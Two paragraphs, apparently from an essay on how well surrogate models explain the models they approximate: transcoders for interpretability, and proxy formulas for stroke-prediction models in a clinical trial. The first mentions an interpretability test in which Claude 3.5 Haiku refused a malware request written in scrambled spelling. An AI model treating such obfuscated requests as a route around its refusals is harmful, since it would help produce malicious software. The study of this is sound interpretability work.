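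Later work has not removed the problem. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's and fail on other inputs. They try to reduce this risk by training it on varied text and making it match every layer, not just the output. But when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, almost every node in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. The graph could not explain why the model refused, although the error terms made this failure visible.

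More encouragingly, Liu and Yang's proxies matched the stroke models well on patients who joined the trial later. But those patients came from the same trial and had the same 25 facts on record, so they were not very different from the earlier ones. A hospital in another country, or one that records symptoms differently, would need to compare the proxy with the model on its own patients before relying on the formula or the list of faults.
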